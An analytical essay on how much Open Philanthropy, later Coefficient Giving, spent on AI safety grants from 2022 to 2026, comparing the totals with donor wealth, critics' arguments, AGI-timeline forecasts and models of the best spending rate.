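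The AI total includes the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 but not Moskovitz's 2021 investment in Anthropic, because that was not a grant. Moskovitz has since said, however, that he and Tuna made the investment "to promote safety, not racing". The quotation comes from a New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners*.

### The share of all giving

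Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants across all causes in 2022, and Berger put annual giving at more than $750 million in his review of 2023. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, so the 2024 total was very roughly two-thirds of a billion dollars. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. That may be too low, since Berger told Smith in late August that it had already spent more than twice as much as in the whole of 2025.

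On these figures, at most about 18% of the money went to AI in 2022 and 6% in 2023. On the wider official measure, the share was about a quarter in 2024, about a third in 2025 and perhaps half in 2026. The change of measure exaggerates the rise between 2023 and 2024, but not the later rise.

### The donors' capital

The AI grants look much smaller when compared with what Moskovitz and Tuna own. Good Ventures Foundation had total assets of $4.0 billion in June 2022, $5.9 billion in June 2023 and $7.9 billion in June 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Its charitable payments across all causes were $344 million, $338 million and $377 million in the financial years ending in those months. Between July 2013 and June 2024, the foundation took in about $6.1 billion in contributions and paid out about $1.6 billion.

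Forbes reported in a late 2025 video that the couple also gives through donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money already promised to charity. It put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with about $10 billion more in the foundation and an unstated sum in those funds. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife giving away their $20 billion fortune*, put the personal fortune and the foundation at $10 billion each, so the $20 billion in the headline includes the foundation's money.

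Published estimates of Moskovitz's wealth are inexact. In November 2022 he said that one was about half of another, and that the higher one was close but left out about $3 billion in foundation assets.

The approximate scale is still clear. The $46 million for 2023 was about 0.8% of the foundation's assets that June, and a smaller share of the couple's total wealth. The $351 million for 2025 was under 2% of the roughly $21 billion that Forbes counted. A billion dollars in 2026 would be about 5% of that $21 billion, though some of it may come from other donors.

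The Anthropic stake could make the capital much larger. Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, and in early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit. According to Forbes, Tuna said they wanted to put any significant return back into philanthropy and avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. Forbes estimated the stake's value at $500 million in late 2025. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, it was worth billions, according to the article that Matrice Jacobine reposted. A spokesman for the couple declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell how much of this money Coefficient Giving will be able to direct, or when.

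## The argument from the gap, and what spending the estimates imply

Even for someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, whether $46 million a year is too little to spend on preventing it depends on what the next million would do. Open Philanthropy's critics mostly believed it would do a lot, and they gave two arguments for spending more, often in the same paragraph. The share argument is that AI should get most of the money because it makes up most of the risk of an existential catastrophe. The rate argument is that donors should spend more now, because any money they haven't spent when AGI arrives will come too late to help.

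### What the critics said

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its foundation had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks, and its grantees suddenly needed money. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky (2022) warned that Open Philanthropy would have to raise its funding bar because more projects would be competing for its grants. A reader named Jakob urged it to spend much more for about a year instead. As Jakob remembered it, Open Philanthropy had long blamed its slow growth on a shortage of good projects ready to start. He argued that there were now plenty of projects that were already under way, had been vetted by people Open Philanthropy trusted, and were about to run out of money.

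James Ozden replied that FTX had chosen these projects when money was plentiful, so many of them might fall below a sensible new bar. He preferred three-month grants to help people wind down and move on. Michael Dickens thought both were right, because more projects were ready and a field with less money should be choosier. Another reader, Denkenberger, pointed out that this assumes the field had been spending about the right amount before the collapse. Anyone who expected more billionaires to take up the same causes could justify spending at least as much as in 2022.

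Jakob's best point, made later in the exchange, was that the researchers, ideas and vetting were all still there and only the money had gone, so each remaining dollar should have been doing more good than before. This is a reason to think that extra grants were unusually valuable in late 2022, whatever one believes about when AGI will arrive.

In March 2024, Berger announced the plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over several years. A commenter called this potentially "wildly conservative", now the most quoted phrase in the dispute. They guessed that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, less than 1% of the more than $20 billion they assumed it could eventually spend. Doubling would raise annual spending to at most $300 million, or less than 2%. They said that the people who had thought hardest about AGI very often gave it even odds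 of arriving within ten years, and that a respectable share gave it even odds within five. They also cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, in which AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of a 17% chance of existential catastrophe over the next century.

The $150 million figure was generous to Open Philanthropy, since the outside count for 2023 was $46 million. But the forecasts were not Open Philanthropy's. The highest answer on its 2023 panel was a 45% chance of AGI within 20 years, which is much less aggressive than a 50% chance within ten. To that extent, the commenter was accusing the staff of having the wrong timelines rather than of ignoring their own.

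The commenter also thought there were probably decent ways to spend over $300 million a year, and suggested field-building, independent research without mentors, and using AI to automate safety research. The complaint depends on this claim, but it had the least support, because the commenter named kinds of work rather than projects with budgets. A staff member replied that the main obstacle was a shortage of staff.

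Another critic complained of "very mixed messages". The critic wrote that Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time person making technical safety grants, yet seemed readier to pay for policy work and for recruiting people into the field. The critic guessed that all of this made up only roughly 30% of its spending. To the critic, Open Philanthropy came across as measured and cautious, and other large donors remained hard to interest. A reader added that hundreds of people were going through training programmes and finding little money for the work they had trained to do, which struck the reader as unethical by ordinary standards.

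The official totals partly support this. In the full-year figures for 2024, technical research got just over a quarter of the money for the wider group of AI programmes, and field-building probably got more. One can object to that balance without a view on when AGI will arrive. But some graduates of the field-building programmes will have found work at AI companies or in government, so the size of the mismatch is unclear.

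Yudkowsky, who feared AI more than Open Philanthropy's staff did, suggested in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that funders who think AI is many years off and probably survivable tend to pay for papers that do more harm than good. Someone who agrees with him about both the danger and the papers should have wanted Open Philanthropy to spend differently, not simply to spend more.

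### Open Philanthropy's own appeal for more money

By October 2025 Open Philanthropy was making a similar case to other donors. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which it published a month before renaming itself Coefficient Giving, calls efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". It estimates that philanthropic funding for climate work was roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives about $450 million to $750 million for AI.

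The comparison shows that AI safety was a small field. It doesn't show that climate philanthropy is the right size, or that a dollar would do as much good in one field as in the other. It also covers all philanthropists, and Open Philanthropy was already supplying a large part of the AI money. Its $168 million for 2024 was between 22% and 37% of the implied total, or more if the $168 million leaves out policy grants. The field could be small because others neglected it, even if Open Philanthropy was doing all that anyone could reasonably ask.

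Two other statements in the appeal support the critics more. One was that adding money to known opportunities was still very impactful. The other was that the grants Open Philanthropy could recommend to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants (the last ones judged worth making).

Some excellent grants were going unfunded because Good Ventures wouldn't pay for them. But part of the advantage of other donors' money came from who was giving it, and Good Ventures couldn't have matched that by giving more. A group working on European policy benefits from having European donors, and a conservative group from having conservative ones. Many grantees also wanted Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their money, so a dollar from someone else could allow Good Ventures to add another.

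The appeal was a sales pitch to people able to give $250,000 a year or more, and it describes the field in 2025, not 2022. Still, an organisation that tells donors their money would be very impactful can't easily argue that the field had no use for more funding.

### AI's share of the risk and of the money

In a 2022 reply to Karnofsky, Will Aldred argued that because FTX's money had all gone to longtermist causes, losing it left global health with a larger share of the remaining funding. He asked whether Open Philanthropy should move some money from global health to longtermist causes, though he admitted that any particular ratio was fairly arbitrary. After 50 votes, his comment had a net agreement score of minus one, and he concluded that the question was controversial.

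Jonathan Paulson asked whether Open Philanthropy had moved money the other way when FTX arrived. Tyler Johnston looked at the grants database and found no sign that it had. If he was right, Open Philanthropy had not been adjusting its split to balance the whole field, and Aldred was asking it to adopt a new policy.

To decide where to put the next dollar, a funder needs to know how much it would reduce each risk, not just how large each risk is. Ord attributes 10 percentage points of risk to AI and 7 to everything else. If another $100 million could cut either the AI risk by 0.01 points or the other risks by 0.02, it should go to the other risks, even though they are smaller.

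Money should be divided in proportion to risk if every doubling of spending on a danger removes the same fraction of that danger, whichever danger it is. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the money already going to it. The best split makes that ratio the same for every risk, so AI should get 10/17 of the money, or 59%.

The answer changes if AI risk is harder or easier to reduce than the other risks. If doubling the spending removes half as large a fraction of AI risk as it does of the others, AI's share falls to 5/12, or 42%. If it removes twice as large a fraction, AI's share rises to 20/27, or 74%. Someone who thinks AI is the largest danger could defend any of these shares, depending on how much difference they think money makes. The calculation covers spending by all funders, so a single funder should give more to whatever the others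 neglect.

AI's share of Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks was already above all three figures. According to Coefficient Giving, the wider group of AI programmes received $168 million in 2024 and biosecurity received $30 million, so AI received 85% of the total. Its share in 2025 was 84%. In those years, critics who used the share argument could therefore only have been asking Open Philanthropy to take money from its work outside catastrophic risks, such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

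Ord's percentages can't settle that question, because malaria is not an existential risk. To compare the two, a donor has to decide how many malaria deaths prevented now are worth a given cut in the chance of human extinction. Jack Lewars told Aldred that, as he understood it, Open Philanthropy already held all its programmes to one standardised bar, in which case money would move to AI whenever the AI grants looked better. But the staff rarely calculated how AI grants measured against such a bar, and the organisation uses worldview diversification because it doubts that a common scale is possible. A critic who wants AI to get most of the whole budget therefore has to reject that policy, or argue for giving the worldview that favours AI a much larger share.

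### How much money would come too late

The rate argument avoids this difficulty because it is only about whether the donors are too slow to spend money they have already set aside for AI.

The most sceptical member of the 2023 panel put the chance of AGI within about 20 years at 10%, and the least sceptical put it at 45%. If AGI has the same chance *p* of arriving each year, the chance of it not arriving in 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That equals 90% for the most sceptical panellist and 55% for the least sceptical, so *p* is about 0.5% and 3% respectively.

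Suppose a donor plans to spend a fund in equal yearly amounts, and AGI arrives after seven years. A 20-year plan leaves 13/20 of the money, or 65%, unspent. A 50-year plan, about what a couple in their thirties might choose in order to give steadily for life, leaves 43/50, or 86%.

These percentages concern an event that was fairly unlikely on the panel's forecasts, which imply a chance of about 4% to 19% that AGI arrives within seven years. A donor should also care about the average loss across all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probability.

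| Plan | Unspent if AGI arrives after seven years | Average loss if the chance of AGI in 20 years is 10% | Average loss if that chance is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts for 20 years | 65% | 5% | 25% |
| Equal amounts for 50 years | 86% | 12% | 48% |

The table leaves out investment growth. On the most sceptical panellist's estimate, ordinary returns would probably make up for the loss under either plan. On the least sceptical panellist's estimate, a 50-year plan would waste almost half the fund on average and would be hard to justify.

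Suppose, for simplicity, that the yearly chance of AGI stays constant, that doubling a year's spending always adds the same amount of safety, that the safety lasts, and that money is useless once AGI arrives. Because grants help only if they are made before AGI arrives, the donor should maximise the sum, over all years, of the chance that AGI has not yet arrived multiplied by the logarithm of that year's spending. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend a fraction of the remaining fund each year equal to the yearly chance of AGI. Investment returns don't change this fraction, because they make the fund larger later on but each dollar then buys proportionally less safety.

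The panel's forecasts imply spending between 0.5% and 3% of the AI money a year. Cotra's August 2022 forecast, which gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, also implies about 3%. A 50% chance within ten years implies 7%, and a 50% chance within five years implies 13%. These rates differ mostly because the forecasts differ, so critics who wanted 10% a year were largely disagreeing with Open Philanthropy about timelines.

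There are reasons to spend faster than the simple rule suggests. Research goes out of date. A new organisation may take years to do its best work, so a grant made a year before AGI may be nearly as useless as one made afterwards. Some other catastrophe might also make the work pointless, and adding 2% a year for that risk would raise the panel's range to 2.5–5%.

The main reason to go slower is that much better grants may appear later. Some people defended Open Philanthropy's pace by saying it expected to find opportunities 10 to 100 times as cost-effective within a few years. One critic found this highly implausible and replied that, if it were true, Open Philanthropy should stop making grants, raise money and wait. Companies' spending on AI research had been growing by 27% a year since 2015, and the critic doubted that work on alignment had kept up. This reply is strong against anyone who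 expects a tenfold improvement, but much weaker against a funder who expects next year's grants to be 10% better, because a 10% improvement would be enough to outweigh a 3% chance of AGI.

### Two models of the best spending rate

Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a much more detailed model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In it, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well.

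1. The funder starts with $4 billion. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, and the growth rate gradually falls to 8.5%.
2. Each year the funder spends some money on safety research and some on influence over the companies and governments developing AI. Returns diminish steeply: twice the spending produces 1.23 times as much new research, or 1.15 times as much new influence.
3. Both kinds of progress fade. Research loses about 3% of its value a year, and influence loses half its value in under three years. Influence also becomes more expensive as other people compete for it.
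4. Research and influence together make up the world's preparedness. As preparedness increases, the probability that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.
5. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well. It discounts later years by 2% a year, because some other catastrophe might come first, and adds everything up.

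A computer program searches for the spending schedule that maximises *U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *Q*(*t*) e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*, where *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t* and *Q*(*t*) is the probability that it then goes well.

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median dates of AGI and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived straight away, it would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case, and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the best average spending rate from 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year.

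| Year of even odds for AGI | Safety is easy | Safety is medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% | about 30% | about 35% |
| 2040 | about 18% | about 12% | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 15% | about 10% | about 5% |

In every column, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is expected earlier. The effect of difficulty depends on the date. If safety is hard and AGI is probably far off, the funder does best to save, because early money buys little progress on the flat part of the curve and a larger fund can reach the steep part later. If AGI is probably close, the funder has no time to save, so greater difficulty calls for faster spending.

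They compared these rates with actual spending of at most 3%. For Open Philanthropy, they counted $80 million in AI grants in 2021 and assumed that at least one-sixth of about $17.8 billion in committed money was for AI, which gives a rate a little under 3%. The rate would have been about 0.45% of the full $17.8 billion.

Cook and Corlouer compared the faster schedule with spending a constant 4% a year. With a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and safety of medium difficulty, the best schedule improved the result by 39%. With a 50% chance by 2040, it improved the result by 15%, and when AGI was distant and safety was hard, by less than 2%. A funder with long timelines could therefore spend much faster or slower than the best rate without doing much harm.

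Much of this depends on guesses. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, sometimes no more. The starting fund also went out of date when FTX collapsed, less than three weeks after the model came out. It came from an estimate of $32.3 billion for all the donors in the movement, including the $17 billion fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

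Losing that money affects two of the inputs. If the same 15% of the remaining $15.3 billion went to AI, the starting fund would be about $2.3 billion instead of the $4 billion Cook and Corlouer used. Their 20% growth rate also relied on Bankman-Fried's fortune. The movement's money had grown from about $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion with his fortune, but only to $15.3 billion without it, or about 6% a year. Cook and Corlouer had tested a smaller fund and slower growth, and both lowered the best spending rate. With slower growth, the best rate was still higher than actual spending.

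A reviewer who had worked on the same problem thought the general approach was largely right for someone deciding how to spend the entire field's budget, but he judged that mistakes in the model made its numerical conclusions unreliable. One mistake was in an optional feature, in which a warning shortly before AGI lets the funder spend money quickly. The value of waiting for the warning depended on whether money was measured in dollars or millions of dollars, which can't be right. Cook answered that the main results assumed no such last-minute spending, so this mistake did not affect them. He had not yet worked through the others.

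The model also assumes that funders can always find something worth funding, though of gradually lower quality. One reader was unsure whether funders could do much more good simply by lowering their bar, or whether lowering it that far would be a terrible idea and something in the model was wrong. If the model was wrong, the reader wondered whether lavish spending would damage the field's reputation, or whether funders had already made every grant that seemed to do more good than harm. If either was true, the best spending rate would be lower than the model's, however soon AGI was coming.

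In November 2022 Cook added a version that varied nearly all the inputs at random, to find an answer that worked reasonably well across many possible worlds. He also used the same returns to spending before and after the warning, as he had proposed in response to the reviewer. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before then and 6% after. He warned that he had run few samples, but these figures are still a better guide than the 35% at the top of the earlier range, which applies only if AGI is close and safety is hard.

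Another researcher's simpler model gives lower rates. The funder in this model decides once a decade how much to spend, without knowing how much research will be enough. If AGI arrives before enough research has been done, everyone dies. If enough has been done, the funder can spend any remaining money on other good things.

If the odds of AGI reach 50% around 2050, the funder's best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If they reach 50% after 100 years, the best rate is zero for the first 50 years and about 1% a year after that. If they reach 50% after only ten years, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% later.

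The difference comes partly from how money left over after AGI is valued. In an earlier draft, that money had no value, and the funder spent a much larger percentage each decade, in some cases everything. Anyone who thinks philanthropists would still have useful things to buy after a safe AGI should keep some money back. But even this researcher thought it more likely than not that the best rate was above what longtermist donors were spending at the time. The two models give different rates for a donor with short timelines, 5% a year in one and 30% in the other, but both suggest that 1% is too low for anyone who expects AGI within a few decades.

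### Whether AGI is a deadline

By 2025 people were arguing about whether money would still matter after AGI. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a forum discussion from that February, one commenter asked why anyone would think capital would stop being useful. Another read the original post as advice more for giant donors like Open Philanthropy than for individuals.

The case for holding money back became much bolder in 2026. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who had written timelines reports at Open Philanthropy, made the case for waiting to spend most philanthropic money until the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They considered investment returns of 10 to 100 times plausible for a philanthropist who took transformative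 AI seriously, and they argued that AGI is not a hard deadline.

Carol N (2026) reported in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that MacAskill's draft had a large donor giving about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She and her colleagues thought the share should be more like 30% to 50%. Spread over the three years and five months that remained, 5% is about 1.5% a year, and 30% to 50% is about 9% to 15% a year.

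Her first reason is that other donors' money will grow too. Suppose a donor could either give $1 billion now, supplying half of the year's philanthropic money, or wait until the investment grows tenfold to $10 billion. Other future donors have most of their wealth in AI companies, so their money would also grow tenfold. If they were going to give $100 billion a year, they would now give $1 trillion, and the donor who waited would supply only about 1% of the total. This assumes that a donor's influence depends on their share of all giving, which is too simple if there are enough good uses for the whole trillion.

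Her other reasons are more practical. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, new organisations take years to work out what to do and earn people's trust, and funders learn by making grants and seeing what happens. Spending more later can't make up for those years. MacAskill had partly agreed, saying that spending now to give more effectively at the crucial time would often look best.

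A reply to the post identified a deeper disagreement. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, some futures are enormously better than others, so much of the value lies in steering toward the better ones. That view gives a funder good reason to want money during and after the arrival of AGI, whereas a funder mainly worried about extinction has to spend it beforehand. Most of Open Philanthropy's published risk estimates concerned catastrophe, so on those estimates AGI was much closer to a deadline for spending, though perhaps not a complete one.

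Critics sometimes add that a donor should give extra weight to the possibility that AGI comes soon, because money would have more influence in that case. The research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that this overlooks major advantages of longer timelines, and that a donor should judge the influence of money separately from the likelihood of each date. If influence is about equal in the early and late cases, the donor should decide how fast to spend based on the probabilities alone.

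By September 2026 Coefficient Giving favoured spending sooner. It reasoned that money organisations receive today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It also expected a wave of new donors and wanted organisations to be ready to use their money well. This is close to Carol N's case, and a funder that accepts this reasoning should not save most of its AI money for later. Much of the reasoning also applied in 2022, since organisations needed time to grow then, but the expected wave of money and the shorter timelines were newer.

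### Five per cent of what?

Turning a spending rate into a budget requires deciding how much money the rate applies to. The critic of March 2024 used everything the donors might ever give away, more than $20 billion, as the total. Cook and Corlouer counted one-sixth of Open Philanthropy's money as money for AI. Half is a reasonable figure in between, because in 2018 Open Philanthropy expected its long-term causes combined to get at least half of the available capital, and AI was the largest of them.

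| Money the rate applies to | 0.5% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year | Actual rate in 2024 ($168 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $20 billion | $100 million | $600 million | $1 billion | 0.8% |
| Half, or $10 billion | $50 million | $300 million | $500 million | 1.7% |
| One-sixth, or $3.3 billion | $17 million | $100 million | $167 million | 5% |

Someone who thinks 5% is right could therefore conclude that Open Philanthropy's $168 million was a sixth of what it should have been spending, a third of it, or exactly the right amount.

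A funder can raise its spending rate without making any more grants by deciding that less of its money is for AI. The one-sixth figure makes Open Philanthropy look prompt because it treats AI as a fairly minor cause, which is what people making the share argument object to. Dividing by the whole $20 billion has the opposite fault. It assumes that all the money intended for malaria or farm animals was meant to go to AI eventually, which builds the share argument into what looks like a calculation about timing.

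The best rate may also depend on the size of the fund. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder with ten times as much money spends a much larger percentage each year, because it can quickly reach the steep part of the curve. A funder with a tenth of the money saves instead. If AI's share of the capital was too small, the right correction might have been to raise both the share and the yearly rate.

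With $10 billion as the base, the simple rule and the 2023 panel's forecasts give a yearly AI budget of between $50 million and $300 million. Open Philanthropy spent $46 million in 2023, close to the $50 million implied by its most sceptical panellist's forecast and less than a sixth of the $300 million implied by its least sceptical panellist's. The $168 million it spent in 2024 was within the range, and the $351 million in 2025 was above it. Spending $1 billion in 2026 would be 10% of the base in a year, a rate that makes sense for someone who thinks there is an even chance of AGI arriving within about seven years.

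These comparisons are rough, because the donors had less than $20 billion after their losses in 2022 and the 2023 total covers fewer kinds of grant than the later ones. They also assume that the next grant would have reduced the risk. If the staff could find only $50 million of useful work in 2023, the other $250 million of a $300 million budget would have gone unspent or paid for projects that achieved nothing.

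## Explanation one: budget limits

Open Philanthropy's AI grants may have been small because Moskovitz and Tuna did not make more money available. If a budget cap was tight enough to explain the totals, the staff would have run out of money and turned down AI grants they thought good enough to fund. The last AI grant they made would also have done more good per dollar than the last grant in other causes, because the cap would have stopped anyone from moving money from those causes to AI until the two were equal.

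Outsiders can't check the second effect directly, because the bar for catastrophic risks exists only as a ranking of grants. When a reader asked in early 2023 whether the marginal grant now had to do two or three times as much good as before, Karnofsky replied that he had no good answer. Outsiders can still compare how far the bars for catastrophic risks and global health moved, and look at what Open Philanthropy did when it had money to spare.

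### Under budget until 2022

A shortage of money explains very little about spending before 2022. In May 2023 Berger wrote that the size and number of good opportunities had mostly limited longtermist spending in the past. Roughly 30% of all funding through 2022 went to longtermist causes, although in 2018 Open Philanthropy had expected to recommend at least half of the available capital for them. Capital and yearly spending are different, but with a gap this large, the longtermist portfolio was not repeatedly running out of money.

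Moskovitz gave a similar account in a forum discussion in early 2023. When a reader asked whether longtermist giving might shrink with Berger in charge instead of Karnofsky, Moskovitz answered that he, Tuna, Karnofsky and Berger had always decided the split between portfolios together, and that he expected longtermist giving to increase. He thought they were underfunding work on existential risk, partly because FTX's foundation was gone and partly because his AI timelines had shortened over about five years. He added that "we weren't at full theoretical budget last year anyway".

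In 2023 the main donor already agreed with the critics' conclusion, at least in broad terms, and said there had been unused room in the 2022 budget. So a budget cap can't have kept the 2022 total down to $119 million.

### The crash and the pause

*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) reports that the donors' available assets fell by about 40% between the end of 2021 and July 2022. Open Philanthropy cut global health funding first, giving $350 million that year to charities recommended by GiveWell instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned. By December, the donors' assets had fallen by roughly half.

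FTX collapsed in November. Berger later wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's foundation to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks, so the collapse more than halved its estimate of total future funding for that work. Where it has no clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that returns are logarithmic, which means that halving the money in a field doubles the good done by the next dollar. By that reasoning, the collapse gave Open Philanthropy a strong reason to move more of its donors' money to catastrophic risks. It also sent many more applicants to Open Philanthropy, the only large funder left, just when it had become much poorer.

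Karnofsky responded by pausing most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, which supplied many of the people working on AI and biosecurity. Staff could still approve urgent grants that were very likely to meet any new funding bar, especially small ones. Open Philanthropy also honoured its existing commitments and gave its core grantees enough money to avoid damaging disruption. Karnofsky expected to ask many applicants to wait about a month and then to fund them within three months. He expected no immediate change to Open Philanthropy's work on global health and wellbeing.

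Open Philanthropy did hold back catastrophic-risk grants for a financial reason, but for less than two months. Karnofsky (2023) announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, and said it had stopped applying about a month earlier. The pause can't explain why AI grants fell by about 60% in 2023, because any grant it delayed from December to January would have increased the 2023 total. If a lack of money caused that fall, it did so through the higher bar for grants that followed the pause.

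### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

Karnofsky described the method in some detail:

1. The head of each team ranked nearly all the grants the team had made over the previous 18 months. The rule was that if Open Philanthropy could make only one of two grants, the one it would choose should rank higher. Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leads, and a number of grants made by FTX's funders went in as well.
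2. Some large grants went in as several pieces, because the first million dollars for a project might do much more good than the second.
3. Separately, Open Philanthropy estimated how much it could spend each year if it wanted the longtermist money to last 20 to 50 years. It assumed that longtermist work would end up with 30% to 50% of all the funding.
4. The staff divided the ranked list into tiers and worked out what it would have cost to fund tier 2 and above, tier 3 and above, and so on.
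5. They settled, with what Karnofsky called a heavy dose of intuition, on funding everything in tier 4 or above. They would fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have qualified for tier 4, and about 70% would have qualified for tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have passed under the new rules. He stressed that the other 45% had not gone to bad grants. The bar had risen because other funding had shrunk and the number of good applicants had grown.

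The best evidence for the budget explanation is that Open Philanthropy would now have refused nearly half, by value, of the grants it had thought worth making in 2021 and 2022. Karnofsky said the staff had chosen the bar for funding partly by asking what they could afford. In principle, he would have preferred to estimate the value of every present and future grant and fund the best. But his attempts had not produced recommendations he understood or believed enough to follow, so he worked from a reasonable rate of spending.

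The evidence doesn't show that AI was short of money compared with other causes, though. If returns are logarithmic, cutting a fixed list of grants to 55% of its cost means raising the bar by a factor of about 1.8. (The factor would be 1.4 at 70% and 2.5 at 40%.) Berger and Oehlsen reported in October 2023 that the global health bar had risen over much the same period from between 1,100 and 1,200 units of benefit per dollar to slightly over 2,000, also a factor of about 1.8. The match is partly luck, since both figures are rough and the 55% covers biosecurity and community-building as well as AI. But it looks as if the funder had lost half its money and raised the bar for every cause, rather than singling out AI.

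### A budget for 20 to 50 years

The horizon in Karnofsky's third step drew the sharpest objections, because many people expected AGI to arrive before the money ran out. He wrote that choosing between 20 and 50 years made no huge difference to yearly spending, which is true at the 5% real return he assumed. The 5-year and 10-year rows below use the same formula.

| How long the money is to last | Share of the starting capital spent each year | Money runs out in |
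|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 23% | 2028 |
| 10 years | 13% | 2033 |
| 20 years | 8% | 2043 |
| 50 years | 5.5% | 2073 |
| Forever | a bit under 5% | never |

The policy Karnofsky adopted was slower than any of these. Under the new bar, he wrote, spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up the capital in 20 years. At a 5% return, using up the capital in that time means spending about 8% of its starting value each year. Half that rate is about 4%, which would let the fund keep growing. Karnofsky meant this as a starting point. He expected good opportunities to grow faster than the capital for a few years, and he wanted to leave room to increase spending.

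Even the shortest horizon he considered, 20 years, looks long against the staff's forecasts. That plan would have run until 2043, and the 2023 panel put the chance of AGI by then at between 10% and 45%. On Cotra's latest forecast, which reached even odds around 2040, the plan would more likely than not have outlasted the period it was meant to pay for. The same is true of the 50-year plan on Karnofsky's own, slower forecast, which reached even odds around 2060.

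A reader named Bogdan asked why Open Philanthropy had not at least considered spending the AI money over 5 to 10 years. That would have meant spending 13% to 23% of it each year, or three to six times the actual rate. Another reader thought it made no sense to fund alignment research slowly over 50 years if AGI was 20 years away. In that case, the reader favored either spending the whole endowment now or investing it in something that would still be useful after AGI arrived.

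Karnofsky answered that it was not obvious that even someone who expected transformative AI much sooner should spend everything within 20 years. He said extra money might be very useful in a "crunch time" just before transformative AI arrived, and even a 10% to 25% chance that it would arrive later was some reason to keep a reserve. He said faster spending could be justified if the opportunities below the current bar were strong enough, but he and his colleagues had looked over the ranking and did not think they were.

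Whether or not that judgement was sound, Karnofsky was describing money that Open Philanthropy had and preferred to keep. The post gives no dollar figure for the budget, but one reader counted 142 longtermist grants in the grants database, worth about $235 million over the 18 months, or about $157 million a year. Karnofsky expected spending to stay flat or rise. If spending had stayed flat, the 20-year plan would have allowed about $310 million a year for catastrophic risks.

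Global health money was on a faster schedule than money for catastrophic risks. The model that Berger and Favaloro described in July 2022 favoured spending 8% to 10% of the remaining assets each year on work like that of GiveWell's charities, over a 50-year horizon. Six months later, the catastrophic risks portfolio started at about 4%, though its staff thought a deadline might be coming. The two figures come from different methods, and the slower rate assumed growth. The comparison is still the best evidence that the budget was tighter for AI than for malaria, and the advisers drew up that budget themselves.

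### Money moves towards catastrophic risks

In 2023 Open Philanthropy cut its funding for GiveWell's global health charities, which is not what we would expect if a cap had been protecting other causes at AI's expense. It promised them $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year, down from $350 million in 2022. The yearly reduction of $250 million was more than five times the 2023 total for AI safety grants.

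Berger and Oehlsen gave several reasons for this cut. The donors' assets were still down by about a third from the end of 2021. New programmes had found other good uses for global health money. Opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks had also grown, and a review of how to divide the money had left global health spending on a lower path than the staff had expected. GiveWell (2023), which was losing the funding, cited "a shift in strategy toward opportunities in other areas" along with the fall in assets.

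GiveWell's charities took so much of the cut because their funding was the easiest to reduce. A charity that hands out bed nets can use another $10 million almost as well as the last $10 million, so many of its possible grants sit close to the funding bar, and a small rise in the bar rules out a lot of them. Research grants vary much more in value, so fewer of them sit near the bar and a small rise rules out fewer. Open Philanthropy had also already promised about 75% of the money it expected its own global health and wellbeing programmes to spend in 2024, which left little else to cut.

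Berger announced the outcome of the whole review in March 2024. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks without lowering the bar set in January 2023. It had less money than in 2021, but the collapse of FTX's foundation and the rapid progress of AI had both strengthened the case for this work. Open Philanthropy estimated that the supply of grants above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, which would double it in under two years, though there were early signs of a slowdown. If the growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to either lower the bar or give the money to another portfolio, and it had not decided which. It expected to review the split again before the end of 2026.

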